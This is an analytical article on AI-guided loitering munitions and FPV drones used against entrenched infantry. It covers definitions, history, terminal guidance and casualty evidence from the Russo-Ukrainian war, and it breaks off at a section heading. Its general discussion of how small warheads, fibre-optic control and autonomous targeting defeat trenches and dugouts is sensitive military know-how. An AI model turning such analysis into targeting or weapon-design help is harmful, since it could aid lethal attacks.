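# AI-guided loitering munitions against entrenched infantry and fortified positions: military value, payload limits and humanitarian law

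## What loitering munitions are and how they came to be used against entrenched troops

A loitering munition is an expendable armed aircraft that can search or wait over an area before diving into a target. The smallest fit in a soldier's backpack and the largest weigh 150 kilograms or more. The warhead is inside the airframe, so an attack destroys the aircraft. Israel built the first commercially successful type in the late 1980s to destroy radars. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have used loitering munitions, together with much larger numbers of cheap piloted drones, against soldiers in trenches, dugouts and fortified buildings. Some recent models carry software that recognises a target, or keeps tracking it after the operator's radio link fails.

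That use has started two arguments. Soldiers and analysts disagree about how much a warhead of a few kilograms or less can do to people under a roof of logs and earth, and about whether such weapons can take over work that armies have given to artillery and aircraft bombs. Lawyers, governments and campaigners disagree about how much of an attack decision a person may hand to a machine. Both arguments depend on which weapon is meant, and people use the names inconsistently.

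### Definitions, and where they blur

The most influential early definition of a loitering munition, from the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions In Focus* (2017), is an unmanned aircraft that carries an explosive warhead to ground targets beyond the operator's line of sight and can stay airborne long enough for the operator to decide when and what to strike. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, also describe an expendable aircraft but put more emphasis on the sensors that help it detect a target. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* defines the term much more narrowly, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, reserving it for weapons that search for targets and attack them without a human decision. Israel's radar-hunting Harpy meets that definition, but almost no weapon carried by infantry does.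 The broader sense is now the common one, so a weapon can be called a loitering munition whether a person or a program picks its target.

The weapon's neighbours differ from it in what happens between launch and impact.

| Weapon | Control after launch | Can it search or wait? | Does it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar or artillery shell | Usually none | No | No |
| Homing missile | Its own seeker, sometimes with an operator | Very briefly | No |
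| Loitering munition | Operator, autopilot or both | Yes, for minutes or hours | Some types can, if they have not attacked |
| FPV drone | A pilot watching through its camera | Until the battery runs down | Rarely |
| Bomber drone | A pilot or an autopilot | Yes | Yes, after dropping its munitions |

These categories overlap. NATO's glossary defines a missile as any self-propelled munition that can be steered on its way to the target, and Missile Matters' *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones* points out that a long-range attack drone fits that definition. A loitering munition fits it too. In practice, a crew fires a homing missile at a target it has already found, or very nearly found, but may send a loitering munition to search for a target when it knows only the general area and the type of target. The crew can also usually call off the attack while the loitering munition is on its way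 down, which is impossible with a shell.

The first-person-view (FPV) drone is harder to distinguish from a loitering munition. It is a cheap single-use attack drone, usually a quadcopter (a small aircraft with four rotors), which the pilot flies by hand through its camera. It can hover and look around, so some writers count it as a loitering munition too. In practice, though, a reconnaissance drone has often found the target before the FPV takes off, and the FPV does not fly a patrol pattern on autopilot. Journalists use these terms even more loosely. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drone glossary* (2025) applies "FPV" to small reconnaissance drones as well as attack drones, and lists larger bomber drones among the aircraft that fly into their targets, although a bomber drone in the strict sense drops its load and returns.

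"One-way attack drone" is the widest label. Gettinger (2023), in *One way attack*, treats loitering munitions as the larger part of that family; the rest fly to fixed coordinates on programmed directions. Sources disagree about how to classify Iran's long-range Shahed-136, which Russia also uses. James Page, in *Clear Warning*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, calls it a loitering munition and objects to calling it a drone, on the grounds that drones come back. Missile Matters classes it as a missile. Under Gettinger's scheme, a Shahed on its way to a power station would be a one-way attack drone that does not loiter. These labels matter because a figure for what "drones" hit or how many casualties they caused may combine FPVs, bomber drones and purpose-built loitering munitions, whose prices and warheads differ considerably.

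### From radars to vehicles to people

Loitering munitions began as an American idea. In 1973 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a project called AXILLARY to develop cheap drones, inspired by hobbyists' model aircraft, that would circle until an enemy radar switched on and then dive into it. Gettinger quotes the Air Force's director of reconnaissance and electronic warfare, who told Congress in 1975, "We don't want a man in the loop." The aim was to save money, since a remote pilot and a crew to recover the aircraft both add cost and complexity. AXILLARY and its successors never produced a working weapon, but Gettinger thinks they probably contributed to the Harpy, a successful weapon built by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI).

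The Harpy flies to an area its operator has chosen and circles there for up to nine hours, searching for radar signals in frequency bands loaded before launch. When it detects a match, it homes in on the source. If the radar shuts down, the Harpy can break off and resume circling. The operator has decided to destroy any enemy radar in that area during that period, and the machine selects which one. Radars suit this method unusually well because they broadcast signals with known signatures that few other things on a battlefield resemble.

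Finding a silent vehicle is much harder, and the US Air Force spent about fifteen years on the problem. Its Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) is often dated to 1998, but preparatory work began in 1990 and the first test flight was in July 1994. The seeker was a laser radar that measured distances across the scene, built a three-dimensional picture and compared the shapes in it with stored ones. Barela (1996) reported in *Anti-armor Einstein*, an article for the Air Force's own magazine, that it could tell military from civilian vehicles and then identify the type of tank. Warwick reported in *Flight International* that, in the last flight of the unpowered version, the test vehicle dropped from a light aircraft 1.8 kilometres away and selected a Scud missile launcher from an array of tank targets. It carried no warhead, but the manufacturer said it would have scored a direct hit.

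The step to a powered weapon came in 1998. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Powered Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (P-LOCAAS)* (1998), a request for bids issued that August, called for a miniature munition that could search a broad area, then identify and destroy "the entire spectrum of ground mobile targets" on its own. The target price was $33,000 each for 12,000 munitions. Lockheed Martin won a contract worth about $33 million in December. The Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, lists up to thirty minutes of flight for the powered version and a search area of 33 square nautical miles, about 113 square kilometres. The Air Force put the seeker's performance requirements in a classified annex.

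The Air Force eventually cancelled LOCAAS. Its target list covered tanks, trucks, radars, air-defence launchers and missile launchers. These are all rigid objects whose shapes engineers can measure in advance, whereas a soldier lying in a trench has no such shape.

Loitering munitions could also be used against people once operators could see targets through a camera. The Harop, which IAI showed in 2009, carries daylight and infrared cameras and a two-way data link, so an operator can watch the video, choose a target and call off the dive if something changes. Because the operator identifies the target, the weapon can attack anything a person can recognise. In the Nagorno-Karabakh fighting of 2016, a Harop struck a bus carrying Armenian soldiers. In the six-week war of 2020, Azerbaijan used Harops and smaller Israeli types on a larger scale, against air defences, vehicles, guns and troops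 in hill positions that Armenian forces had held for decades. According to Bode and Watts, armies appear over time to have turned these weapons on people and a wider range of military objects.

Manufacturers responded with many more types of one-way attack drone. The Center for the Study of the Drone counted roughly 35 types in eight countries in 2017. Six years later, a survey that Gettinger describes found more than 210 types from 32 producer countries. About 13 percent of the later total are old or abandoned designs, so the growth is somewhat smaller than the two counts suggest, though still very large.

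The war in Ukraine turned loitering munitions from a specialist weapon into one used on a mass scale. From 2022 Russia flew its Lancet, and Ukraine received American Switchblades and Polish Warmates. Both sides then began fitting explosives to racing-type quadcopters, and by October 2023 each was producing thousands of these FPV drones a month. The front had largely stopped moving by then, so many of the available targets were entrenched soldiers. Jamming spread nearly as fast as the drones, which gave both sides a reason to try onboard software and fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a thin trailing cable. Use surged again in the war between Iran, Israel and the United States that began in February 2026. RUSI's commentary calls it the first major inter-state war in which both sides used loitering munitions and drones from the start. The Iranian strikes it describes hit bases,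 radars, an airport and a hotel, so they provide little evidence about attacks on entrenched troops.

### The small types made for infantry

An infantry platoon has long been able to shoot at what it can see and drop mortar bombs on what it can locate. Manufacturers designed small loitering munitions to fill the gap between the two, when the enemy is behind a wall, on the far side of a roof, or over a ridge and about to move.

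The Spike Firefly, which the Israeli company Rafael unveiled in 2018, seems designed for street fighting, where the enemy is close and the obstacle is usually a wall with open air above it. It is a tube 40 centimetres tall, weighs about three kilograms, and hovers on two rotors turning in opposite directions. A soldier can send it over a wall or around a corner to look, then either attack or bring it back. It can fly for fifteen minutes, with a control range of 500 metres among buildings or 1,500 metres in the open; an upgraded version from 2025 reaches five kilometres. Keeping it portable limits the warhead to about 350 grams. Israeli forces first used it in combat in Jenin in July 2023 and afterwards in Gaza.

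IAI's Rotem L does a similar job at longer range. It is a quadcopter of about 6.5 kilograms that one soldier can set up in under a minute and control from a tablet up to ten kilometres away. It can fly for half an hour carrying its warhead. It can also land at a vantage point and watch for up to nine hours, so a small unit can wait for an enemy to leave cover. Unlike a mortar bomb, it can be recovered if no target appears.

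The other well-known types have wings, so they fly further but cannot hover. AeroVironment's Switchblade 300 gave American special forces a munition they could carry on their backs and use against targets out of sight, without waiting for an aircraft. AeroVironment's marketing chief, quoted by Bode and Watts, said the operator indicates what the camera should look at and the onboard computer flies the munition there. Bode and Watts put the likely price near $50,000, compared with $6,000 in early press reports and about $140,000 for a Hellfire missile.

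Poland's WB Group started producing the Warmate in 2016. It weighs under six kilograms, flies for about an hour and reaches 30 kilometres, well beyond mortar range. Its autopilot can follow a route, circle a point, or fly wherever the camera faces. The Lancet, from the Russian firm ZALA, is larger and has two sets of X-shaped wings. Its best-known targets in Ukraine are artillery pieces, which are expensive and sit well behind the trenches. They move soon after firing, so shells aimed at their last known position often miss. Ukrainian crews have been building cages of chain-link fence, wire mesh and logs around their guns since 2022, and one analyst thought the cages were mainly for protection against Lancets.

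Few of the weapons in this list were designed to attack bunkers. Their designers wanted to hit enemies who were out of sight or on the move. A soldier in a dugout is out of sight but also protected by a roof, and a munition's ability to fly around a corner helps only if the dugout has an opening on the other side.

### How much the machine does

The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone wears goggles and steers by hand, and needs a usable picture all the way to impact. Jamming can cut off the picture. Uneven ground can also block it, because a drone that drops low near its target may lose its line of sight to the antenna just when small corrections matter most.

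In terminal guidance, which soldiers and manufacturers also call "pixel lock" or last-mile guidance, software controls the last part of the flight. The operator selects the target in the video, and the software keeps the aircraft pointed at it. The Harop works this way, and the Warmate's video tracker can finish an attack after the link is lost. Such software can track a patch of the image without identifying what it shows, so it will follow a farmer's shed if the operator selects one.

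In an autonomous weapon system, software selects the target within limits that people set before launch. The Harpy selects radars this way, LOCAAS was meant to select vehicles, and newer weapons reportedly select other kinds of targets.

Target recognition, meaning software that finds and classifies objects in the camera image, is not specific to any one of these arrangements. It may only draw a box around a shape and leave the person to confirm or reject it. How meaningful that confirmation is depends on how much time the person has and how many aircraft need a decision. WB Group claims that one operator can control ten Warmates at once in a coordinated attack, but Bode and Watts doubt that an operator doing this can think properly about each target.

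The same weapon can also become more or less autonomous over time. In the early 2000s, IAI added a data link to the Harpy so that people could direct it to targets. LOCAAS was originally designed to work without an operator, but in October 2005 it flew with one who could redirect it, according to SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests LowCost Autonomous Attack System* (2005). The Switchblade could become more autonomous, since AeroVironment officials said at the start of 2023 that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". Outsiders usually cannot tell from wreckage or a video clip which mode a weapon was in. Bode and Watts could not establish whether or when armies had flown the Harpy and Harop in their autonomous modes.

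In 2017 the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI reported that the performance of automatic targeting software fell rapidly as surroundings became more cluttered and the weather worsened. The software has improved enormously since then, but a shelled trench line, full of churned earth, netting, timber and abandoned kit, is about as cluttered as surroundings get. Better software also cannot identify soldiers who are hidden from the camera.

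### Why a soldier below ground is hard to see and hard to hit

A soldier standing in an open field is fully visible, but a trench deeper than his height hides him from anyone at ground level. A camera in the air can see into the trench, but it must be nearly overhead to see the floor, because from an angle the near wall blocks the view. Netting or branches partly obscure the view from above, and a roof blocks it completely. Thermal cameras do not solve this problem because they detect heat from surfaces and cannot see through them, so a layer of earth hides a warm body very well.

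A soldier in a trench is hard to hit. A rifle bullet flies nearly flat, so it passes over the trench or buries itself in the bank in front. A mortar bomb comes down steeply and can fall in, but the trench is perhaps a metre wide and unguided bombs scatter over tens of metres, so most burst on the surface outside. There they kill mainly with fragments of casing, which fly outwards in more or less straight lines and pass over a man below the surface. The soil stops fragments that fly towards him, because they are light and irregular and lose speed quickly in earth. Trenches also bend every few metres, which keeps a burst in one stretch from sweeping the next.

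Artillery can hit troops in an open trench by bursting shells in the air, which throws fragments downwards. Troops protect themselves with overhead cover, and about half a metre of packed earth on a sound timber roof stops the fragments of most shells. This gives much less protection against a heavy shell or bomb that buries itself before exploding, and none against blast that comes in through the doorway.

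Steerable munitions are attractive against dug-in troops because they don't rely on luck to find the slot or the doorway, but they have to be very accurate. The published figure for the Warmate is 1.5 metres, meaning that half of the munitions land within that distance of the point of aim. If that figure holds in combat, more would hit the ground beside a metre-wide trench than fall into it, and the earth that stopped the mortar's fragments would also stand between the troops and a small warhead exploding on the lip.

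## The case that small guided munitions are now the main weapon against entrenched troops

Supporters of small guided munitions argue that a pilot can often fly one in under a dugout's roof without having to break through it, and that constant danger outside wears down the soldiers whom no pilot can reach. Many Ukrainian commanders hold some version of this view. Molloy (2026) argues it at length in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre based on 38 interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and with Australian officials and specialists. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, has supplied much of the argument about AI. Most of these people talk about "drones" in general, not any one type.

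### Finding a position and getting inside it

Reconnaissance drones watch the front almost continuously, and a soldier who shoots gives himself away. Rob Lee, an analyst and former US Marine who talks regularly to Ukrainian brigades, told ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that Russian infantry often advance with a small quadcopter following them. If Ukrainian troops open fire, the quadcopter's operator sees where the shots came from, and FPVs, larger attack drones or artillery then hit the position. Ukrainian commanders therefore often tell their infantry to hold fire unless the Russians come within 20 or 30 metres. Lee thinks an attacker who has located a position can usually destroy it. He counts artillery among the means, so this is partly an argument for reconnaissance drones rather than attack drones.

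These munitions are also cheap enough to use against a single soldier. Lee puts the price of a guided rocket at about $200,000, whereas a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). Ukrainian forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, by Molloy's figures. Russian infantry now usually advance in ones and twos, and no army could afford to fire guided rockets at targets that small.

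A skilled pilot can steer an FPV into a trench or through a window. Going underground used to protect troops because earth and walls block the radio signal, but fibre-optic drones are controlled through a cable. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, first documented Russian ones at the front in March 2024, and Ukrainian units soon had their own. One of Molloy's interviewees described flying fibre-optic drones along hallways, down stairs and into basements, and said dug-in troops had lost the places where they could once rest.

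The cable's spool adds weight, which leaves less for explosives, and the fibre catches on branches. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot down some of the drones with shotguns. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500. An FPV that can follow a man into a basement is therefore less expendable than the $350 model, though a short spool presumably costs much less than a long one.

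The attackers can strike the trench from far away. One interviewee told Molloy that Ukrainian FPV groups work 10 to 20 kilometres behind the line of contact and move forward when they need to. They are safer there than infantry assaulting the same trench, but both sides now hunt drone crews, and Molloy calls the operator the number one target. A crew's antennas can give away its location.

### Life under constant threat

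This threat affects far more soldiers than it hits. Lee told ChinaTalk that in some brigades infantry spend at least three months at the front without relief. Six or nine months is common, and a few men have stayed for over a year. They live in basements or in holes dug into tree lines, and they rarely go outside. Some see so little daylight that their eyes need time to recover. Heavy bomber drones drop almost all their food, water and ammunition. One infantryman told Lee that he slept a couple of hours a night and that FPVs or other weapons hit his position almost every day. When he left, he had to walk 18 kilometres.

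Wounded men may wait a long time for help because helicopters do not fly to the front line and, in many places, vehicles can reach it only in terrible weather. A casualty has to walk, be dragged out, or wait for a remote-controlled ground robot, and evacuation by robot can take twelve hours or more. Lee has heard of soldiers who left a tourniquet on for about a month and lost the limb, and of others who died of illness in their positions. He also mentioned a study, cited by Ukraine's military ombudsman, which found that after about 40 days at the front soldiers lose much of their effectiveness and stop caring much whether they survive.

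Much of this pressure comes from attacks well behind the trenches. Another of Molloy's interviewees said front-line soldiers are often in good cover and "quite difficult to target with drones". The worst disruption was 5 to 15 kilometres further back, where people and supplies have to move. Ukrainian troops used to rotate after about a week, but the danger of the journey and a shortage of replacements made each stay longer and longer.

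Russia has used the same method. In mid-2025 its FPVs, particularly fibre-optic ones, threatened all the roads into Kostyantynivka, Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction*. The institute thought strikes on Ukrainian equipment along the supply routes were helping Russian troops advance quickly towards Pokrovsk.

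This is probably the strongest part of the case, but it concerns isolating a position, not destroying it. Isolated troops can hold out for a long time. Molloy describes a Ukrainian unit near Avdiivka that survived encirclement in 2025 because drones delivered ammunition and rations for days until relief arrived. The infantry Lee describes were exhausted and often ill, but many were still in their positions after six months.

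### What the loss figures count

Supporters often cite the share of losses that drones cause. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, Watling and Reynolds (2025) attribute 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems to drones. They visited five Ukrainian brigades and several assault units in November 2024 and January 2025, and describe their paper as field notes rather than an academic study. Most of the later figures cover losses of people rather than equipment.

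| Figure | What it counts | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | Damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, all tactical drones | Watling and Reynolds, from fieldwork |
| About 80% | Battlefield casualties, all tactical drones | Molloy, 2026 |
| About 80% | Battlefield casualties, small drones carrying explosives | Kyiv Independent, 2026, with no source given |
| 100% | Casualties from drones, in the view of "a couple" of Ukrainian brigade commanders | Lee in ChinaTalk, from conversations |
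| About 2% | Casualties from small arms in one Ukrainian corps | The corps's head surgeon, quoted by Lee in ChinaTalk |

The equipment figure covers items such as tanks, guns and trucks, so it has little bearing on men in a dugout. The casualty figures are more relevant, but they do not separate FPVs or loitering munitions from other drones. According to data from a Ukrainian scheme that gives units points for filmed strikes, the most effective strike system of 2025 was the Vampire, a heavy bomber drone that carries up to 15 kilograms. Some of the casualties attributed to drones were therefore caused by a reusable aircraft with a much larger payload than most FPVs carry.

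It is also unclear how anyone arrived at 80 percent. In the same study, Molloy contradicts that figure by writing that artillery still causes most battlefield casualties. The 80 percent figure fits better with what commanders told Lee. But Molloy also credits drones with 86 percent of the targeting data that Ukrainian commanders receive, and casualties from a shell aimed by a drone crew could be counted under either drones or artillery.

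None of these figures shows where the casualties were when they were hit. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, counted 35,203 Russians killed or seriously wounded in April 2026, the Kyiv Independent reports. Russia gained 141 square kilometres that month, at a rate of about 250 casualties per square kilometre. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Fedorov said in February that losses above 200 per square kilometre would make further advance impossible. The April total covers all weapons, and Russia was on the offensive that month, so many of those men were probably moving between cover when they were hit. The total is therefore weak evidence about troops who stay in a trench.

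The surgeon's estimate is more relevant, because that corps is defending Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad and its infantry spend most of their time in cover. It shows that rifles and machine guns cause very few of the casualties, but it does not separate those caused by drones from those caused by shells or by the glide bombs that Russia drops on both towns.

Drones of all kinds probably cause most casualties at the front now, though a shortage of artillery shells may explain part of their share. These numbers don't show whether drones cause most of the casualties among soldiers who stay inside a well-built position. Some analysts also think drones have complemented older weapons rather than displaced them; CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* takes this view of artillery, tanks and infantry.

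### Positions taken without infantry

Ukraine has reported at least two operations in which drones and robots took a defended trench on their own. If accurate, these reports are better evidence than a percentage.

The earlier one took place in December 2024 near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. According to Molloy, Ukrainian forces sent in dozens of ground robots and FPVs with no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns while FPVs attacked from above. Molloy writes that the attack destroyed the Russian positions and that the surviving machines then returned behind Ukrainian lines. She does not mention anyone occupying the ground afterwards.

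In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position for the first time without any infantry. The Russians surrendered and Ukraine had no casualties, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Zelensky's claim goes further than the Lyptsi account, since the defenders gave up the position. He also said Ukraine's ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year. That total is weak evidence about assaults, because these robots have mainly carried supplies and evacuated the wounded.

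Neither account gives the number of defenders or describes their shelters, so it is hard to judge how much either operation proves. The garrison in 2026 may well have been small. Lee told ChinaTalk that Russian lines are much weaker now than in the summer of 2023, when Russia had good fortifications and deep minefields. A surrender is also better evidence of the defenders' morale and supplies than of what the warheads did to the position.

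Keeping a captured position is harder still. Molloy reports that in late 2025 Ukrainian troops used a single robot with a machine gun to hold a frontline position for almost six weeks. This was a defensive task, however, and the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Molloy accepts the army cliché that a drone cannot hold ground, and Lee has not met a brigade that thinks it has enough infantry.

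### Why supporters expect AI to widen the effect

Operators steered the ground robots at Lyptsi by remote control, so the operation saved lives but still needed many people. Ukraine is short of them. Livingstone reports that frontline units often have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and that in some sectors at most twelve soldiers hold five to ten kilometres of front. Commanders use drones, robots and minefields partly because they do not have enough infantry.

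Drone attacks take a lot of people too. One of Molloy's interviewees said that a mission such as destroying Russian positions in a trench involves a pilot, an antenna technician, a specialist who prepares the warheads, a driver, a commander, a protection team, and separate groups to fly the reconnaissance and relay drones. Russia also has trouble finding operators. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that a Russian drive to recruit students had reached only 16 percent of its target after four months.

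According to The Decoder's summary of Bondar's report for CSIS, AI terminal guidance removes the need for a stable radio link and a highly skilled pilot, which frontline units often lack. Bondar also found that it raises hit rates enough that one or two drones can often achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. If so, each crew could attack more targets in a day. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100, cheap enough to fit to an ordinary FPV drone.

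These systems also shorten training. Bondar found that soldiers learn to use them in 30 minutes to a day, whereas an instructor told Molloy that Ukrainian FPV pilots do about 40 hours on a simulator and then 40 hours of live flying. The comparison is a little unfair, because the short course presumably teaches only how to lock on to a target the soldier has already found. An operator watching a group of infantry also has to work out whether they are attacking, bringing reinforcements or evacuating wounded, which another interviewee thought took battlefield experience.

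A dugout entrance is in one way an easy target for terminal guidance because it does not move, but the operator still has to find it and approach from an angle that lets the drone get in. Target recognition could help with the search. Lee described the Hornet, an American-designed attack drone costing under $5,000, whose software draws boxes around possible targets of the type the operator has chosen, with some false positives. Ukrainian units have mainly used it against trucks on supply roads, which are much easier to recognise than a covered hole in a tree line.

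AI probably contributed very little to the early loss figures. Ukraine's armed forces bought their first 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country made around two million drones of all kinds, so about one in 200 had the technology. Watling and Reynolds did their fieldwork that winter, so human pilots must have done nearly all the damage behind the 60 to 70 percent figure. The technology has since spread, and Lee says most longer-range attack drones can now lock on to a target for the last kilometre. Molloy was more cautious in 2026, describing AI terminal guidance as immature and unreliable at scale. Even a reliable version would mainly reduce the skill needed from the pilot, and the crew would still need a driver, a technician and someone to prepare the warheads.

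## The case that they supplement artillery and bombs

Watling and Reynolds attribute 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to drones, but they do not conclude from this that drones have replaced artillery. They attribute the high share partly to Ukraine's shortage of guns. One brigade they describe had four working howitzers for 18 kilometres of front. A brigade with so few guns will attack most targets with drones, whether or not a drone is the best weapon for them, and this raises the share of losses that drones cause. Ukrainian officers told Watling and Reynolds that drones alone were inadequate.

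Analysts who hold this view accept that small guided munitions kill many soldiers. They argue that these munitions work best alongside heavier weapons, and that some tasks in taking or holding a trench still require a shell or a bomb.

### How much the shortage of guns explains

Ukraine came to depend on drones partly because it had few alternatives. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, writes that after the failed offensive of 2023, and with American aid interrupted, Ukraine concentrated on a method that worked and that it controlled. Ukrinform reported in *Ukrainian military's effective use of drones cannot compensate for lack of ammunition* that, during an earlier ammunition shortage, analysts at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) judged that FPV drones were partly making up for missing shells but that artillery could hit much harder.

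Senior officers in Ukraine's drone regiments also told Watling that Ukraine uses FPVs very inefficiently because it lacks alternatives, and that they could do far more with a wider choice of weapons. These officers have no obvious reason to understate the value of drones, so their testimony carries more weight than the same complaint from a gunner would. Watling also noticed that drone crews could see many more targets than they could hit.

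A rough test suggests that the shell shortage does not fully explain the drones' share of the damage. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in February 2025 that Russia's advantage in shells had fallen in a year from about ten to one to almost two to one, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine cut Russia’s artillery advantage from 10:1 to 2:1, Commander-in-Chief Syrskyi says* (2025). If the shortage were the whole explanation, the drones' share should have dropped as the gap narrowed, but it seems to have stayed high. In February 2026 Syrskyi credited drones with about 60 percent of fire damage at the front and artillery with 40 percent, Kyiv Post's *Syrsky* reports.

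The test is imperfect, since the ratio could have narrowed because Russia was firing less, and Ukraine was also flying far more drones by then. In UNITED24 Media's report of the same remarks, the 60 percent is a share of the firepower used, which would measure effort rather than results. On either reading, Ukraine's top commander gives artillery a much larger part than estimates that drones cause 80 percent or more of casualties would suggest. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 9, 2026* (2026) likewise describes Ukraine's defence as combining a constant drone threat with artillery, older crewed weapons and prepared positions.

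Watling and Reynolds also compare two attacks on tanks. In one, Ukrainian crews spent hours immobilising a single tank with FPV drones, while in the other, five sensor-fuzed artillery shells stopped three tanks in two minutes. *155mm BONUS*, a product page from the manufacturer KNDS, describes one such shell that detects armoured vehicles, moving or parked, and strikes them from above. The comparison is an anecdote, and it doesn't show how often either weapon fails. It also has little bearing on trenches, because these shells search for vehicles. But it illustrates the officers' complaint, since the drone crews were spending hours on a job that the right shell could do in minutes.

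### Russia had the shells and adopted the drones anyway

Russia had far more shells than Ukraine and still adopted loitering munitions on a large scale. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) trace how this happened in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, using public strike data, Russian military journals, and interviews with four specialists and two Ukrainian soldiers.

In 2022 the Russian army relied on massed artillery fire. One journalist described a barrage of 480 rockets at a single Ukrainian position. Such barrages became harder to sustain once Ukraine used American HIMARS rocket launchers to destroy ammunition stores, which forced Russia to scatter the rest. Ukrainian troops were also spreading out, so each barrage fell on fewer of them. Western guns outranged and outshot many Russian ones. Russia needed a way to hit small targets at longer range with less ammunition, and the Lancet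 loitering munition provided it.

LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that tracks Ukrainian losses, recorded 777 Lancet strikes in 2023 and just over 1,800 in 2024. About 1,300 of the 2024 strikes were against guns and rocket launchers. So Russia mainly used its best-known loitering munition to help its artillery fight Ukraine's, and used it comparatively little against trenches. Russian units often shelled a gun position first, then sent one Lancet after another, and turned to laser-guided shells if the Lancets failed.

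Kaushal and Cranny-Evans tested whether Lancets let Russia fire fewer shells by comparing Lancet strikes with reports of shelling in three sectors over about 130 weeks. Weeks with more Lancet strikes tended to have less shelling, but the correlations were weak, between −0.28 and −0.31, and explained less than a tenth of the variation. They could also mean that units flew Lancets because they had run out of shells. To see which came first, the researchers looked at shelling one, two and three weeks after a change in Lancet use. The estimated drop was largest after three weeks, but its margin of error included no drop at all. They see only a hint that Lancets replaced some shelling.

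Russia kept using its heavier weapons. In the summer of 2024 its guns and rocket launchers fired about 45,000 rounds a day, partly thanks to North Korean supplies, and its aircraft released more than 40,000 glide bombs over the year. An aircraft can drop these from 40 to 70 kilometres away, beyond the reach of most Ukrainian air defences. The bombs can't follow a moving vehicle, but they can hit fixed targets such as trenches and fortified buildings, and some weigh three tonnes. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe them as an effective way to reduce defensive positions quickly. In the battles for Bakhmut, Avdiivka and Chasiv Yar, Russia used bombs, shells and drones together.

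Some of Kaushal and Cranny-Evans's evidence suggests that drones are replacing artillery. One Ukrainian unit lost 80 percent of its men to FPV drones in four days without seeing a Russian soldier. A survivor said the Russians sent FPVs first and used mortars and artillery only if the drones failed to get through. Russian military writers also expect drones to take over part of artillery's role in suppressing the enemy, while the guns fire fewer and more accurate rounds. A few want drone brigades with no guns. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans conclude that drones have complemented artillery, not replaced it. That seems right for the army as a whole, but drones have clearly replaced artillery in some tasks.

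A shortage of shells cannot fully explain the rise of drones, because Russia wanted them too while its army was firing tens of thousands of rounds a day. But Russia had more choice of weapons than Ukraine and also kept buying shells and bombs, which supports the view that drones supplement them.

### What each weapon does when troops take a defended sector

Watling's 2025 paper gives the most detailed published account of how these weapons are used together against entrenched troops. He studied three Ukrainian assault units, two drone regiments and two brigades that were trying out new equipment. These units had done unusually well, and he warns that most of the army does not fight this way. He combined several officers' descriptions into one sequence, which usually takes five to ten days.

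| Task | What does most of it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Find guns, drone crews and supply routes | Reconnaissance drones and electronic eavesdropping | They can watch a wide area for days |
| Destroy exposed equipment behind the position | Attack drones, or eight to ten shells | Fragments are enough |
| Destroy dug-in drone crews and protected jammers | Laser-guided shells | Small drones carry too little explosive |
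| Cut off supplies and replacements | Bomber drones laying mines, then FPVs | They can threaten a route continuously |
| Wear down the defenders and pin them in place | FPVs and bomber drones | Anyone who moves becomes a target |
| Suppress the defenders during the assault | Artillery, rockets, and guns on ground robots | Jamming disrupts the attackers' own drones |
| Clear and hold the position | Infantry, with tanks and armoured carriers | Someone has to enter the trench and stay |

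Drones do most of the isolating and pinning of defenders before the assault, which supporters of the first view would count as evidence for their own case. Ukrainian crews only need to make the defenders lose at least as much on each relief or supply run as it brings in, so they do not try to stop all movement into the sector.

Guns matter most against fortified positions, some of which are too well protected for the drones available. Watling says a drone could be built with a big enough warhead, but it would be larger, more expensive and more likely to be shot down. A laser-guided shell carries enough explosive and arrives fast, and jamming doesn't affect it.

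During an assault, the attackers jam radio frequencies heavily to protect their infantry from Russian drones, which also interferes with their own FPVs. An unguided shell needs no radio link, and it can collapse a fighting position that a smaller charge would leave standing. Fibre-optic drones would also keep working, which weakens this argument a little, but they carry less explosive for their size.

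According to Watling's sources, attackers who succeeded with these methods lost about 5 percent of their force in favourable terrain and 10 percent in unfavourable terrain. Unsuccessful assaults by other methods lost up to 50 percent. Watling warns in a footnote that the sample is small and that the figures come from two commanders who had developed and used the tactics. The figures also compare successful attacks with failed ones, which skews the comparison. Commanders who use these methods can stop at any stage, so the least promising attacks never become assaults. Units able to use these methods also have better training and more equipment than most. The figures are consistent with the case for mixing weapons, but skilled infantry or careful choice of targets could account for much of the difference in losses.

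### Weather, jamming and speed

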